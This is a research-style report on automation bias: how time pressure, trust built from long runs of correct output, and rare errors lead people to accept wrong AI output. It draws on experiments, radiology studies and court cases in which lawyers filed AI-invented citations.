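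Shaw and Nave also pooled the three experiments and reported that time pressure did increase surrender. It roughly tripled the odds of following a wrong answer rather than rejecting it in favour of the right one (p = 0.044). Most of that change came from people who rejected the chatbot's answer but found it harder under time pressure to work out the right one themselves. The share of trials in which people rejected the wrong answer and found the right one fell by about 12 percentage points, to 6.2%, while the share in which they gave a different wrong answer rose by about 8 points, to 13.8%. By these figures, following wrong answers became only about four points more common.

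Rewards and feedback had a much larger effect. In the third experiment, with 450 people, one group earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether each answer was right. These participants rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% in the group without rewards or feedback. They also followed its right answers slightly more often, so they had become more selective rather than more suspicious in general. Because the group received both rewards and feedback, the experiment does not show which helped. Immediate feedback is also rare at work. A lawyer, for example, may not learn that a citation is false until weeks after filing it, if at all.

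### Longer tasks with language models

Two 2026 experiments used time limits closer to those of office work. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) gave 393 people either 10 or 30 minutes to write a reasoned essay. Each participant played a city council member deciding whether to accept a company's offer to settle a water pollution case, and could use seven documents of varying reliability. Some had a GPT-4o chatbot throughout, some had it only for the first or last third of the time, and some never had it. Essays earned points for valid arguments, references to the documents and assessments of how trustworthy the sources were, and lost points for fabrications and other errors.

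With 10 minutes, people who had the chatbot throughout scored 3.5 on average, and those without it scored 2.8. With 30 minutes, those with the chatbot scored lower, at 4.7 compared with 5.8. Neither gap was significant by itself, but the chatbot's effect depended significantly on the time available. The extra 20 minutes raised the average score by 3.0 points for people working without the chatbot and by only 1.2 for those who had it throughout. People who had the chatbot from the start also consulted barely more documents while writing when they had more time.

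Zhi and colleagues found no case in testing where the chatbot misrepresented a document, so their experiment does not show whether people under pressure would miss its mistakes. It does raise doubt about whether a later deadline would help, because people who start from an AI's answer may not spend the extra time going back to the sources.

In *Offloading Score*, Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) came closer still to a real deadline. They hired 40 experienced freelance programmers to build web applications with any AI tools they liked, and gave half of them one hour and the other half four. Software recorded their work, and a language model estimated the share of steps that AI had saved each programmer compared with doing the whole job by hand. A programmer who took 60 steps on a job that would have taken 100 without AI would score 0.4.

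The average score was 0.45 with the one-hour limit and 0.31 with the four-hour limit, a significant difference. Programmers with one hour reused the AI's output with little or no change in 25.6% of their interactions with it, compared with 11.9% for those with four hours. Both groups averaged about the same number of steps with AI, 17 and 18. Those with four hours did more work of their own around those steps, 157 steps compared with 132, though the difference in total steps was not significant.

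Padmakumar and colleagues designed the experiment to validate their score. They took it as established that time pressure increases reliance, and looked for a measure that would show it. They cited Rice, Swaroop, Haduong and Smith, and a face-matching study by Hua, Hancock and Carragher, among others. Several other measures, including the share of AI-written code in the finished program, did not differ significantly between the groups. The experiment also did not count the faults the programmers submitted, which matters because reusing code unchanged is harmless if the code is sound, and a programmer may have tested it first.

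### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Time limit | When the AI's answer appeared | Effect of the limit on accepting wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosbach and colleagues | 10 seconds per image | with the image, two weeks after a first judgment | same overturn rate, greater reliance overall |
| Swaroop and colleagues, first experiment | 60 seconds suggested per puzzle | with the puzzle | no significant change |
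| Swaroop and colleagues, second experiment | 60 seconds suggested per puzzle | with the puzzle | increase |
| Haduong and Smith | 30 seconds to earn a bonus | after a first judgment | increase, clearest with ChatGPT's explanations |
| Shaw and Nave | 30 seconds per question | on request | little change in how often people followed them |
| Zhi and colleagues | 10 or 30 minutes | at set times | not measured |
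| Padmakumar and colleagues | 1 or 4 hours | on request | not measured |

The experiments also differ in who set the pace. The pathologists and Shaw and Nave's participants faced countdowns that ended their chance to answer, and neither group accepted wrong answers clearly more often. The increases occurred where people could run over the limit, though they then lost a bonus or saw a red clock. With so few experiments, this may be a coincidence. But it could matter for office work, because most office deadlines let people decide how long to spend on each item, and Haduong and Smith's participants hurried more than they needed to when they had that choice.

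It also matters whether people see the advice before or after they answer. In Swaroop's second experiment, the timers increased agreement with flawed advice among people who saw it before answering. Those who had to commit to an answer first agreed with it less often under the same timers. A person who sees a suggestion first tends to start from it and adjust, and adjusting takes time. Swaroop and colleagues cite an experiment by Rastogi and colleagues in which giving people longer helped them move away from an AI's suggestion and use their own knowledge. Someone editing an AI draft is more vulnerable, since the draft usually exists before the editor has formed a view. Answering first protects people only partly, since Haduong and Smith's participants did so and still gave up correct judgments.

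The tasks also differ in whether anyone could verify an answer within the time limit. Ten seconds is not enough to count the cells in an image, and no amount of time would let a participant verify a hotel review. But a participant can test an answer to the bat-and-ball question in a few seconds. If the ball costs 10 cents, the bat costs $1.10 and the total is $1.20, not the $1.10 in the question. Shaw and Nave's participants followed wrong answers nearly three-quarters of the time even with no time limit, so lack of time cannot have been the main reason they didn't test those answers.

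### From seconds to days

None of the experiments that counted wrong answers let participants open an outside source, as someone checking a court filing or a news article must do. They show how people judge an answer in a hurry, but not how a deadline affects their ability to look things up. A 30-second limit leaves less time to think about one answer, while a one-day deadline leaves ample time to think about any one item but perhaps not enough to look up all of them.

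A deadline can therefore increase unchecked output even if it does not make people defer to AI more readily, as with the lawyer who had one hour for 30 citations. Shaw and Nave's result does not contradict this, because their participants had no lookups to skip. Findings that time pressure increases reliance on AI also do not apply neatly to longer deadlines. People with days to work can start earlier, ask for an extension, share the task or cut what they have not verified, but they may also be tired and have other work due. Rosbach and colleagues note that pathologists' time pressure normally comes from the number of specimens waiting, not from a countdown on each one.

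The most direct test would give professionals AI-drafted documents containing *seeded errors*, known mistakes planted to measure whether reviewers catch them. It would randomly give some people an afternoon and others a week, then record which sources they opened and which errors they released. None of these studies did that with legal briefs, patient letters, news articles or code. None of them held the working day fixed and varied the number of documents due, which is how a throughput target creates time pressure. Some lawyers who filed invented citations have blamed a deadline, which is plausible but untested.

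## How trust in a tool reduces checking

People accept wrong output partly because they lack time and partly because they trust the tool. That trust usually grows with experience. When a tool is right many times in a row, people have good reason to check it less, but they may cut back further than its accuracy justifies.

### How a run of correct output leads to fewer checks

In the earlier cost example, looking up a citation took $20 of the lawyer's time and saved the lawyer personally an average of $9 when 2% of citations were false. The saving rises in proportion to the error rate, so a lookup seems worth $20 to the lawyer only if they believe more than about 4.4% of citations are false.

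Suppose the lawyer starts by expecting one citation in ten to be false, with only as much confidence as someone who has looked up ten citations and found one false. After n further lookups that find no false citations, the estimate falls to 1/(10 + n). After 13 it is 1/23, or about 4.3%, and the lawyer stops checking.

A lawyer can easily stop checking a tool that isn't reliable enough. If 5% of its citations are false, the lawyer should keep checking, but the chance that the first 13 lookups are all fine is 0.95¹³, or about 51%. A lawyer who stops checking also loses the chance to correct their estimate of the tool's reliability.

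Attention can also fade without any decision to stop checking. At first the lawyer compares the parties, the court and the quotation with the database entry. After dozens of matches, the lawyer expects another and only glances at the case name. The lawyer can still truthfully report looking up every citation, but would now miss an invented quotation attributed to a real case. A more accurate tool produces longer runs of correct citations between errors. If 2% of citations are false, there are 49 correct ones for every false one, and if 0.2% are false, there are 499.

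### Rare targets in visual search

The best evidence that people overlook rare things comes from visual search experiments, in which people look for a target, such as a weapon in an X-ray of a suitcase, and report whether it is there. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues varied how often the target appeared. People missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) cites studies that found this "low-prevalence effect" in trained radiologists, airport screeners and drivers watching for hazards. Many real searches involve very rare targets. In North American breast screening, about three or four women in 1,000 have cancer, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*.

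People might miss rare targets because they see less well, or because they become readier to answer that nothing is there. Signal detection theory separates these explanations with two measures:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The hit rate is the share of targets that a person reports. The false-alarm rate is the share of images without a target in which the person reports one. The function z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. Sensitivity, d′, measures how well the person tells targets from everything else. The criterion, c, measures how much evidence the person needs before reporting a target.

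For example, a reviewer who catches 93% of errors and wrongly flags 7% of sound items has z values of 1.476 and −1.476, which give a sensitivity (d′) of 2.95 and a criterion (c) of 0. If d′ stays the same but c rises to 0.95, the miss rate rises from 7% to 30% and the false-alarm rate falls from 7% to about 0.8%. Wolfe and colleagues found these miss rates, but the false-alarm rates are invented.

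Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. They found that when targets were rare, people's criterion for reporting one rose by about 1.8 standard deviations, a very large shift, while their sensitivity did not change significantly. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so selective publication may have inflated the average.

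The shift was larger when people learned after each answer whether it was right. Caruso and colleagues suggest this is because nearly all the feedback confirms that "absent" was correct. A lawyer who looks up one citation after another gets similar feedback. Someone who only rereads drafts seldom finds out what they missed, so the laboratory figures may overstate the shift for them.

Mind wandering may also be part of the explanation. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls 1,420 times, with the T present in either 10% or 50% of the displays. After a quarter of the searches, they asked whether the person's mind had wandered. People missed more targets when it had, and once the researchers accounted for this, the target's rarity explained little of the remaining difference. They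 still concluded that rarity probably has some direct effect.

People searching for rare targets reported more mind wandering on searches with a target, but not clearly more on searches without one. This weakens the case for mind wandering. If long runs without a target make minds wander, people should report more of it on both kinds of search, because they didn't know in advance which was coming. They may have based their reports partly on what had just happened, since finding a target reminds them of the task.

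Checking a draft differs from searching an image because a fabricated case looks the same on the page as a real one. The low-prevalence effect is therefore most relevant to whether reviewers become suspicious enough to look something up, and whether they notice a mismatch when they do. None of these experiments tested either, so applying their findings to AI-written text relies on an analogy, though a plausible one.

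### When a better tool leaves more errors uncaught

The number of errors an organisation releases depends on how often the tool errs and how often reviewers miss the errors. In this invented example, a firm reviews 1,000 citations from each of three AI tools.

| Tool | False citations | Share that reviewers miss | False citations released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 40 | 10% | 4 |
| Somewhat better | 20 | 25% | 5 |
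| Much better | 10 | 30% | 3 |

When the firm replaces the old tool with the much better one, it releases three false citations instead of four. The improvement is smaller than the firm might expect because reviewers now miss 30% of false citations, up from 10%. If they had stayed as careful as before, only one would have got through.

With the somewhat better tool, the firm releases more errors, because false citations halve while the share that reviewers miss more than doubles. This is probably uncommon. In Wolfe's experiment, targets became 50 times rarer and people missed about four times as large a share of them, so total misses still fell steeply. A large improvement in accuracy will usually outweigh the loss of attention, but a small one may not if people stop looking because of it.

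### Radiologists and simulated advice

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with help from a supposed AI system, whose suggestions the researchers had chosen themselves. For each image, the radiologists chose a BI-RADS category, a standard classification that helps doctors decide what to do next. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

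| Experience | Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) reports that even very experienced radiologists, who had worked for more than 15 years on average, misclassified more than half of the images that came with a wrong AI suggestion.

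The radiologists had a suggestion for every image, so the falls in accuracy don't directly measure the harm done by wrong suggestions. If an inexperienced radiologist would have classified 60% of the images correctly alone, for example, then right suggestions added about 20 percentage points and wrong ones took away about 40. Every radiologist also saw the ten correct suggestions, so the experiment doesn't show that these caused the later errors. The radiologists spent less time per image as the experiment went on, which could reflect practice or growing trust.

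*Augmentation or erosion?* adds that the error rate of 12 in 40 was far higher than that of systems in clinical use, and that the readings had no consequences for patients. It treats the experiment as evidence that wrong advice can sway radiologists, but not as an estimate of how often it does so in routine screening. Because the error rate was so high, the low-prevalence effect cannot explain much of the result.

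The review also describes an eye-tracking study of omission errors, in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, but it suggests that a tool's failure to flag a problem can mislead people as badly as a wrong suggestion.

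Trust can also make people more confident in an answer without leading them to check it again. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* examined how radiology residents revised their readings after seeing AI output. When residents changed their stated confidence but not the BI-RADS category, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their first judgment. Their added confidence may not have come from new evidence in the image.

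### Checking figures against their source

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested whether early success makes people less careful. They showed 2,784 online workers ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted from it, and the workers had to say whether the figure was right. The source was on the same screen, so everyone could check. Beck and colleagues planted the errors, modelling them on mistakes language models had made with such tables.

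In Beck and colleagues' experiment, the first three figures were all correct for some participants and all wrong for the others. Everyone then saw the same seven figures, four of which were wrong. The different starts had no meaningful effect on how people judged those seven, which counts against the idea that a few early successes are enough to make people less careful. However, three figures are very few compared with months of using a tool at work, and participants may have arrived with opinions too firm for three examples to change. Beck and colleagues also cite an experiment by Nourani and colleagues in which people relied on a system more, and made more errors, if they saw its strengths before its weaknesses.

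Participants missed errors even with the source in view. They caught 82% of errors in the digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or emissions category. They caught only 31% of figures that broke the definitions in their instructions, because spotting these required understanding the rules. Similarly, a lawyer needs more understanding to decide whether a cited case supports an argument than to confirm that the case exists.

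Correcting an error also takes work. Half of the participants only had to mark a figure as wrong, while the other half also had to type in the right one. Those who had to type in corrections missed more errors but wrongly flagged fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher (68% against 66%), but this difference disappeared when Beck and colleagues controlled for participants' characteristics and the time they took. The extra work therefore changed the kind of mistake people made more than the number. Having to find the right figure may have shown some participants that the AI's was correct, and led others to let a doubtful one stand. A lawyer who rejects a citation may have to find another case and rewrite a paragraph, which is a much stronger reason to leave it in than having to correct a figure.

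A week earlier, some participants had answered a survey about their attitudes to AI. Those with favourable attitudes missed more errors and were less accurate overall. Those with negative attitudes missed fewer errors but rejected more correct figures. Attitudes predicted performance better than demographics. However, Beck and colleagues could not assign attitudes at random, so sceptics may have done better for some other reason. The test also suited sceptics, because more than half of the figures that counted towards the results were wrong. With a more accurate tool, rejecting correct figures would lower their accuracy more.

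In Beck's study, offering a 75-pence bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants made no meaningful difference. The sum may have been too small, or people may already have been trying hard. In Shaw and Nave's experiment, a group that received both rewards and immediate feedback rejected wrong answers far more often. Beck's result makes it somewhat more likely that the feedback was responsible.

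### Do experts resist wrong advice?

Paid online workers have a reason to accept an AI's answer, because they earn more per hour by finishing quickly and seldom care about the result. Studies that use them may therefore exaggerate automation bias among people doing their own jobs. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) found support for this in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, which compared studies of AI systems that explain their recommendations. Nine studies found automation bias and four did not. Five of the nine used online workers on tasks outside their knowledge, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Two others used experts, but on tasks that did not match their work. The evidence of bias was much weaker when experts did realistic tasks, and all four studies that found no bias were of this kind.

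The comparison is suggestive, but it rests on few studies, which differed in more than their participants. Many of those that found bias asked people to predict the future, which is harder than judging a present fact. Ziadeh and Knoche also counted how many studies found bias rather than combining their effect sizes, so some studies counted as finding none may have been too small to detect it.

The mammography experiment shows that lack of expertise cannot fully explain the bias, because its participants were radiologists doing a familiar task. It still fits a weaker objection, that expertise reduces the bias without removing it. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* found a similar gradient, and its nine readers also judged the 20 brain scans without AI. False AI findings cut the share of readings rated as unremarkable from 63.3%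 to 23.3% among inexperienced readers and from 60.0% to 46.7% among moderately experienced readers. The share stayed at 63.3% among very experienced readers. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings, so the study may have missed a small effect on the most experienced group.

Neither experiment shows what happens when mistakes have real consequences. A radiologist who could harm a patient might look more carefully than one in an experiment, but might also have hundreds more images to read that week. *Augmentation or erosion?* also describes a trial in which wrong advice from a language model misled physicians who had all completed training in AI literacy, though the trial used written cases, not patients.

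Expertise seems to offer less protection against rare errors. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between professionals and novices in the low-prevalence effect, the tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare. Experts can recognise a wrong suggestion when they consider it carefully, but their knowledge doesn't stop their attention from fading after hundreds of correct ones. Expertise is also little help with some fabrications. An experienced lawyer may notice that an invented ruling contradicts settled law, but can't tell from knowledge of the law alone whether an unfamiliar and plausible case exists.

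### Rejecting good advice

People can also trust a tool too little. *Algorithm aversion* is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgment. Beck and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Dietvorst and colleagues in which people avoided an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even though it outperformed humans. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a statement by five radiology societies, warns about both algorithm aversion and automation bias.

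*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial in which 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 gained little from it. Their median score was 76%, compared with 74% for those without it, and the difference was not significant. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impressions, or asked the model poor questions, but the trial did not test either explanation.

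In the table of 100 decisions used earlier to explain the overturn rate, people who had seen the AI's advice were right 77 times. They would have been right 60 times if they had ignored the advice, 70 times if they had always followed it, and 90 times if they had followed it only when it was right. The largest gain therefore comes from telling right advice from wrong.

General suspicion doesn't make people better at telling errors from correct output. In signal detection terms, it lowers the criterion but leaves sensitivity unchanged, so people catch more errors but also raise more false alarms. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to help people find rare targets, including making them respond more slowly and having them search in pairs. The only one that worked, inserting bursts of searches with frequent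 targets and feedback, also increased false alarms.

The rarer the errors, the more false alarms a reviewer raises for each error caught. Suppose the reviewer in the signal detection example handles 1,000 items, of which ten contain errors. With the stricter criterion, the reviewer misses three errors and wrongly flags about eight sound items. The more suspicious criterion reduces misses to an average of 0.7 but raises false alarms to about 69. The reviewer catches 2.3 more errors but raises about 62 more false alarms, or roughly 27 for each extra error caught.

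Whether flagging doubtful items is worthwhile depends on what the reviewer does with them. If the reviewer looks each one up at a cost of $20, the 27 false alarms for each false citation caught cost $540, far less than the $10,000 a false citation costs. But if the reviewer deletes every doubtful citation, the brief loses 27 good ones for each false one removed. A doctor who overrides an AI on the same basis would reject 27 correct findings for each wrong one.

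## Court filings with invented citations

Courts keep the fullest public record of how people release unchecked AI output. Lawyers have a strong reason to look up the cases their opponents cite, and a judge who finds a false citation can order whoever signed the brief to explain it. In these explanations, lawyers often state who drafted the text, who signed it and which checks each of them skipped. But they write them in the hope of a lighter penalty, so the explanations are weaker evidence of why the error happened than of the sequence of events.

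### From the model to the judge

A lawyer may ask a model for a precedent that doesn't exist. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) tested what models do when the right answer is missing. Each question showed a passage from a court opinion and asked which of several holdings (what a court decided in an earlier case) the passage was citing. In 1,670 questions, Demir replaced the right holding with one from another case and offered "none of these" as an option. Six text-generating models still picked a holding in 38% to 86% of those questions. The models were inexpensive, ran on low reasoning settings and chose from a list instead of drafting, so these are not error rates for legal briefs. This tendency would still explain how a real case gets cited for an argument it has nothing to do with.

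Wholly invented citations can also contain real parts. In *Davis v. Marion County Superior Court Juvenile Detention Center* (2025), a magistrate judge of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Indiana checked the parts of one such citation. A brief had cited "Perry v. City of Indianapolis" with a docket number, a number in the Westlaw legal database and a date. The docket number belonged to a case with different parties and judges. The Westlaw number led to a New York decision called Rehal v. Weinstein, which had the cited date, 13 May 2019, but did not concern the point in dispute. Typing either number into a database would have shown that the citation was false.

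The drafter then usually hands the work to someone else. In the best-known early case, *Mata v. Avianca*, the New York lawyer Steven Schwartz used ChatGPT to research a brief in an injury claim against an airline. He could not practise in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed and filed the brief on 1 March 2023. Judge Castel found that LoDuca had read it only for style and had trusted Schwartz because they had worked together for more than 25 years. Schwartz had looked for the full text of one of the cases and could not find it, but he cited the case anyway because he believed that ChatGPT could not invent one.

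This is an unusually clear commission error, because Schwartz consulted an independent source, got the right answer and explained it away. A shortage of time is an unlikely cause, since the court had already given the two lawyers an extra month to respond.

Two weeks later, Avianca's lawyers reported that they could not find most of the cases. When the court ordered copies, LoDuca filed the ones Schwartz had gathered. ChatGPT had written those too, according to *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's database of such decisions. Castel fined LoDuca, Schwartz and their firm $5,000, and said the record would have looked quite different if they had admitted the problem soon after Avianca's lawyers raised it.

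Having more people handle a filing does not necessarily mean more checks. In *Lifetime Well LLC v. IBSpot.com Inc*, Kearney (2026), a federal judge in Pennsylvania, described how three people handled a motion. A newly hired law clerk at a New York firm researched it with AI tools from the legal publisher LexisNexis. The lead lawyer told the clerk to "double confirm" the citations, which was the only check anyone requested, and accepted the clerk's assurance without verifying them herself. She then sent the motion to a Pennsylvania lawyer, who signed it without reading the cases, although he had promised the court to take responsibility for her filings. The motion contained at least eight false citations.

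Kearney cites several similar rulings. In N.Z. v. Fenix International, a firm usually proofread sections written by other firms, but skipped this for one section because of its "close relationship" and "long history" with the lawyer who drafted it. That lawyer had used ChatGPT without disclosing it. The court imposed fines of $3,000 on the drafter and $10,000 on the co-counsel who signed. In Dehghani v. Castro, a lawyer outsourced the work to another attorney, did not review it adequately and filed it under his own name, for which he paid $1,500.

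Lawyers who sign in this way are trusting a colleague and may not know that a model was involved. Automation bias therefore describes the drafter's mistake better than the signer's. A signer who has learned to distrust ChatGPT may still fully trust a partner of 25 years, and a warning about AI would not change that.

### The Sullivan & Cromwell motion

Sullivan & Cromwell has more than 900 lawyers, Insurance Journal reported, and is one of the leading corporate firms in the United States. In the case that led to its apology, it represents the liquidators of Prince Global Holdings, a Cambodian conglomerate whose founder faces US charges over forced-labour compounds and investment fraud. The firm filed its emergency motion on Thursday 9 April 2026. Boies Schiller Flexner, a firm on the other side, found the errors, and Andrew Dietderich, who co-heads Sullivan & Cromwell's restructuring practice,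 learned of them the following Thursday evening.

*In re Prince Global Holdings Limited, et al* (2026), Dietderich's letter to the judge on behalf of Sullivan & Cromwell, describes safeguards that many firms lack. Lawyers had to finish two training modules before they could open a generative AI tool, and the firm tracked who had finished them. The training told lawyers to "trust nothing and verify everything". The office manual required them to "independently check all answers, case citations, and other information" from an AI program. The people who prepared the motion did not follow these rules.

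The firm's second safeguard, a general procedure for reviewing legal citations whether or not AI had produced them, also failed. The review missed the AI errors and other errors that, according to Dietderich, seemed to come at least partly from manual mistakes.

The firm attached a list of corrections to 21 paragraphs of the motion. Many are small, such as the wrong volume, page and year for a case called Soundview Elite, and several page references to another case that were a few pages off. Others changed the substance. The motion had quoted a 2023 ruling as describing conduct that "obscured the disposition of estate assets", and the correction replaced this with different words from the ruling. Confirming only that these cases existed would not have caught any of the errors. A reviewer needed to open each decision at the cited page and compare the words.

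The list does not mark which errors came from AI. The firm also re-read its other filings in the case and found more mistakes, including wrong paragraph numbers and incorrect titles for two human-rights reports. It did not believe AI had caused these. Excessive trust in AI is therefore an incomplete explanation, because the citation review also missed ordinary errors.

The motion was an emergency one, but Dietderich never blamed haste. He did not name the tool or say who had used it, how long the reviewers had, or whether they looked anything up. The letter therefore does not show whether time pressure played any part.

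### Lawyers who blamed a deadline

Other lawyers have directly blamed a lack of time. The lawyer in Davis told the court that he made the errors mainly because he had only three days to respond to a motion. He was busy, so he asked a paralegal to draft the brief, and he filed it at 11 p.m. on the due date without reviewing it carefully.

The magistrate judge did not accept this. The parties had discussed the same dispute at a conference on 9 July 2025, three weeks before the brief was due, and the lawyer should have researched his position by then. He also subscribed to the LEXIS database, where he could have checked the citations in a few minutes. The court had found a nonexistent citation in less time than he had been given to write the brief. The judge recommended a $7,500 sanction. The paralegal denied using generative AI, but the judge inferred its use from the citations and added that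 the lawyer had the same duty to check them either way.

In May 2026 a partner at Binnall Law Group apologised for invented quotations in a case about the Trump administration's mass layoffs. He had used Anthropic's Claude to draft a motion because of "tight time constraints", according to Bloomberg Law's *Lawyers Apologize for Fake AI Quotes in Trump Mass Layoffs Case* (2026). He had never drafted a brief with AI before. He checked in general terms that the cited cases applied and sent the draft to an associate for fact-checking, but did not check the quotations himself. As with many of the Sullivan & Cromwell errors, confirming that the cases were real and relevant was not enough to catch the invented quotations.

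*Kaur v. Desso* (Nardacci, 2025) is probably the strongest evidence for time pressure as an explanation. A lawyer was trying to stop the deportation of a woman whom immigration officials had detained near the Canadian border. Four days before a brief was due, he went to an urgent care clinic with a respiratory infection, and he said he lost three days of work to it. He drafted the brief with Claude and did not check it. It included invented quotations attributed to real Supreme Court decisions. He admitted he knew that AI tools fabricate quotations, so ignorance of the risk cannot explain why he did not check the brief.

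Judge Nardacci still found that the lawyer had acted in bad faith, because he knowingly used an unreliable tool and didn't check its output. He could have asked for a short extension. He considered it, but suspected the court would disapprove because his own client had requested emergency relief. By then the court had also temporarily barred the woman's removal from the district, although he still described her deportation as seemingly imminent.

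A late hand-off can leave the last person with no time even when the team had plenty. In a Delaware federal case, local counsel said he had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for its false citations. The magistrate judge found that he and two other lawyers had broken professional conduct rules, but fined only the other two, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. The Pennsylvania lawyer in Lifetime Well has since arranged to receive filings, with copies of every cited authority, at least 48 hours before they are due.

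Lawyers have given many explanations besides deadlines for filing invented citations. For *18 Lawyers Caught Using AI Explain Why They Did It*, 404 Media pulled court records from dozens of cases. A South Carolina lawyer cited haste and a "naïve understanding of the technology". Lawyers in Michigan said they lost their internet connection as midnight approached, with about 1,500 pages of exhibits to file. A Louisiana lawyer said she had verified her citations with an AI-assisted research tool that she had mistaken for an ordinary database. Others mentioned vertigo, malware and a spouse's death. Most often, the lawyers blamed their assistants. 404 Media chose cases in which a lawyer had formally explained or apologised, so the mix of explanations may not be typical.

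### How far to believe them

Lawyers have a reason to plead lack of time, because it can reduce the penalty. Nardacci fined the lawyer in Kaur $1,000, less than the $1,500 to $15,000 that courts had generally imposed in similar cases. She counted the expedited timeline in his favour, along with his illness, his immediate confession and his enrolment in a course on AI. Personal circumstances can matter even more. A New York magistrate judge imposed no fine after finding that an attorney's grief for her husband had caused the mistake, as Smith (2025) reported in *NY Judge Declines Monetary Sanctions Over Fake AI Citations*.

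However, a judge can reject the excuse without showing that it was false. The relevant US rule, Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, requires lawyers to make a reasonable inquiry before filing. A deadline could have caused the lawyer in Davis to skip the check, even if skipping it was unreasonable. The magistrate judge's point that the check would have taken only minutes settles whether skipping it was reasonable. It is weaker evidence about why the lawyer skipped it, because people short of time do skip tasks that take minutes.

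The lawyers' conduct after filing is better evidence that deadlines do not fully explain the errors, because in three cases they left the errors uncorrected after the original deadlines had passed. In Kaur, the government pointed out invented quotations on 20 June 2025, and the lawyer had done nothing about them by the court's hearing four days later. In Lifetime Well, the opponent identified a false quotation on the same day that the New York firm caught its law clerk using undisclosed AI in two other cases. The firm did not recheck the motion. It filed another brief a week later and acted only when the court ordered an explanation. Its lead lawyer cited "tight time constraints" for this delay too. She then ran the clerk's account of the cases through AI detectors, with no sign that she had read the cases themselves. In Mata, the lawyers kept defending their citations for more than two months.

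Some lawyers repeat the mistake, which is also evidence against a single bad week as the cause. Law360's *Judge Says AI Errors Show Atty Can't 'Learn' From Mistakes* describes a ruling in which Judge Failla found that a New York lawyer kept filing unchecked AI citations despite court orders and the threat of sanctions. Pfefferkorn, a researcher at Stanford, analysed 114 US cases in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* and found five lawyers who appeared in more than one. Courts named one of them in four cases within 30 days. A permanently excessive caseload could produce that pattern, but so could a habit of not checking citations.

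Time pressure seems most likely to have contributed by leading lawyers to delegate the drafting. In Davis and Lifetime Well, lawyers facing a deadline gave it to another person, and in Kaur and the layoffs case they gave it to a model. Each lawyer then had a document that looked finished and little time left. This is consistent with the experiment in which programmers with a one-hour limit reused AI output unchanged more often than those with four hours. However, this explanation is an interpretation of four cases, all chosen because the lawyer had mentioned time.

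### Who found the errors

| Filing | Date filed | Who first found false material | Days until found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mata v. Avianca | 1 March 2023 | opponent | 14 or fewer |
| Kaur v. Desso | 18 June 2025 | opponent | 2 or fewer |
| Davis v. Marion County | 31 July 2025 | court | about 6 |
| Lifetime Well v. IBSpot | 4 November 2025 | court | 14 or fewer |
| Sullivan & Cromwell's motion | 9 April 2026 | opponent | 7 or fewer |

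A Delaware state case followed the same course. In *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al.*, the Court of Chancery wrote that the plaintiffs filed a brief on 22 January 2026 and that the defendants identified its fictitious citations and fabricated quotations five days later.

Invented citations are discovered quickly after a brief is filed because the opponent may win the argument by showing that one is false, whereas the author gains little from looking up a thirtieth citation. But opponents do not catch every error. In Lifetime Well, the opposing lawyers flagged one false quotation, while the judge's staff found eight defective citations. In Kaur, the court found two more invented quotations that the government had not mentioned.

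Nobody can tell from these cases what share of false citations is caught, because nobody can count the ones that were missed. The missed ones probably include more altered quotations than invented cases, because invented cases are easier to find.

### What the case counts measure

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and scholar, keeps the most widely used count of these cases. His database contained more than 410 cases worldwide when 404 Media used it in September 2025, and 1,455 on 17 May 2026. By October 2026 it had reached 2,203, of which 1,264 dated from that year, according to Demir. These totals imply that it grew by roughly five cases a day both before and after May 2026. Some of the additions may be older decisions that Charlotin learned about later.

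Charlotin includes a decision in his database if the court found or implied that a party had relied on material invented by AI. He leaves out mere allegations, with some exceptions he describes as judgment calls, and does not try to track every false citation. The database covers people representing themselves as well as lawyers. It has entries earlier than Mata, including an April 2023 decision in which a Brazilian court fined a lawyer who had submitted a fable co-written with ChatGPT.

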